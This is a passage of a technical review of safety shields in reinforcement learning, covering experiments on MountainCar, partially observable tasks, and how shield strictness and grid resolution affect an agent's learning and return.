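A safer way to relax the restrictions of a grid-based shield is to replace the coarse shield with one on a nested refinement of the grid. If both shields use exact successors, the finer one permits everything the agent has already learned to do, and safety holds throughout.

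### A shield learned from data on MountainCar

*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* tests a shield on a version of MountainCar, the task of rocking a car out of a valley. The car must stay between positions −1.5 and 0.6, and the goal is at 0.5. The method estimates from data where the car can stay safe with high probability, and updates the shield as the agent learns.

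The experiment used two learning algorithms, DQN with a neural network and SARSA with a simpler linear model. Each had 30 training runs of 4,000 steps with the shield and 30 without it.

| Algorithm | Shield | Runs with no unsafe step | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | no | 9 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| DQN | yes | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| SARSA | no | 9 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| SARSA | yes | 30 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

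The improvement in safety is far too large to be due to chance. With 30 safe runs out of 30, the failure rate could still be as high as about 14% at 99% confidence. The changes in goal-reaching are small enough that either could be due to chance. If the drop for SARSA is real, the study's explanation is plausible: the car needs momentum to climb the hill, and the shield restricts it near the edge of the safe region.

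Each shielded SARSA run builds its shield from its own data, so in the ten runs that missed the goal, some shields may have blocked every path to the goal, while others may only have slowed the agent down. Searching each run's final shield for a path to the goal could identify some of the runs where the goal was unreachable.

The study used a single lattice of 200 positions by 30 velocities, so it does not show how resolution affects the agent. Neighbouring points are about 0.0106 apart in position and 0.0048 apart in velocity. One step of thrust changes the velocity by 0.001, about a fifth of the velocity spacing.

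The lattice also seems too coarse for the study's safety theorem. To cover the states between lattice points, the theorem subtracts an error term from the estimated probability of staying safe. This term is the product of the number of features in the model (108), the distance to a lattice point, and a constant for how quickly the features change. Here it exceeds 10, even after scaling the features to the size the theorem assumes. Subtracting more than 10 from a probability would leave no safe states, so the experiment must have used a smaller error term, and the evidence for its safety comes from the test runs rather than the theorem.

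### Shields for agents that see only part of the state

Carr and colleagues studied six tasks in which the agent has incomplete information and rewards are rare. Their shields use exact models with 37 to 5,976 states, so the results show how restrictions affect learning without any loss from merged states.

The shield helped most in a maze of traps where the agent does not know exactly where it is. An agent acting at random without a shield crashes after about 12 steps on average. With the shield it cannot crash, and it reaches the exit after about 47 steps. The shielded agent can therefore learn from a success in almost every episode, instead of mostly from failures.

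In a task where the agent must reach a door while evading a faster robot, the shield made little difference. An agent choosing actions at random reached the door in about 1% of episodes without the shield and 8% with it. The shield often permitted every action, and the actions it blocked rarely led to a collision, so an agent that took them was seldom punished. The shield also did nothing to guide the agent towards the door.

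A third task shows how a time limit can make a goal unreachable. A rover with uncertain movements has to cross a grid without running out of fuel. Without a shield, it can often arrive in under 13 steps by risking an empty tank. The shield makes it turn back to recharge before it strays too far from a station. In very short episodes, the shielded rover never reached the goal. In longer ones, it had time for several attempts and learned to reach it.

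The benefit of a shield also depends on how hard the task is without one. When Carr and colleagues let the agents see the full state, one of their algorithms quickly learned the best policy in all six tasks, even without a shield. Shields made little difference in some of the grid worlds tested by Tappler and colleagues, who suggest this was because the agents could easily learn to avoid the pits by themselves.

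Even a shield that is stricter than necessary can speed up learning. In *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), every shielded agent in the video game Seaquest learned faster and performed better than the unshielded one, including those under suboptimal shields. In a second task, controlling a mine pump, one shielded agent learned about as slowly as the unshielded one, while the others learned much faster. The paper's explanation is that a restriction speeds up learning when it agrees with the reward.

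### Return against resolution

No published study appears to plot an agent's return against the resolution of its shield. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues plot return against the amount of data used to build the shield. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares a very strict shield with a very permissive one in a game of Snake, but it changes the permitted risk rather than the model.

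The closest experiments vary how coarsely the agent itself sees the state. In *Learning on Abstract Domains*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained agents that received only the grid cell containing the current state. They compared fine, intermediate and coarse grids on four tasks, with ten training runs for each. All three grids gave almost the same reward in a pendulum task, but finer grids gave better results in MountainCar and cart-pole. In the fourth task, where four cars drive in a line, the rewards fluctuated too much for a clear comparison.

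For the cart-pole, the intermediate grid differed from the coarse one only in dividing the pole's angle ten times more finely. This change alone brought the reward close to that of an agent that saw the exact state. Finer cells may therefore be worthwhile in only one or two variables.

*Performance-Driven Environment Abstraction with Multi-Timescale Learning* (2026) studies an agent that adjusts its own grouping of states while it learns to navigate a grid. With fewer than 20% as many groups as original states, the agent never reached a 60% success rate. Training was fastest when the initial grouping was of intermediate fineness. A very fine initial grouping gave the agent too many decisions to learn, while a single group gave it too little information until it had split the group.

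These results do not apply directly to shields, because a coarse view and a coarse shield restrict the agent differently. On the full strip, an unshielded robot that sees only cells of width 4 can still reach 6 by always moving right, but a robot that sees its exact position and has a shield with cells of width 4 can never reach 6.
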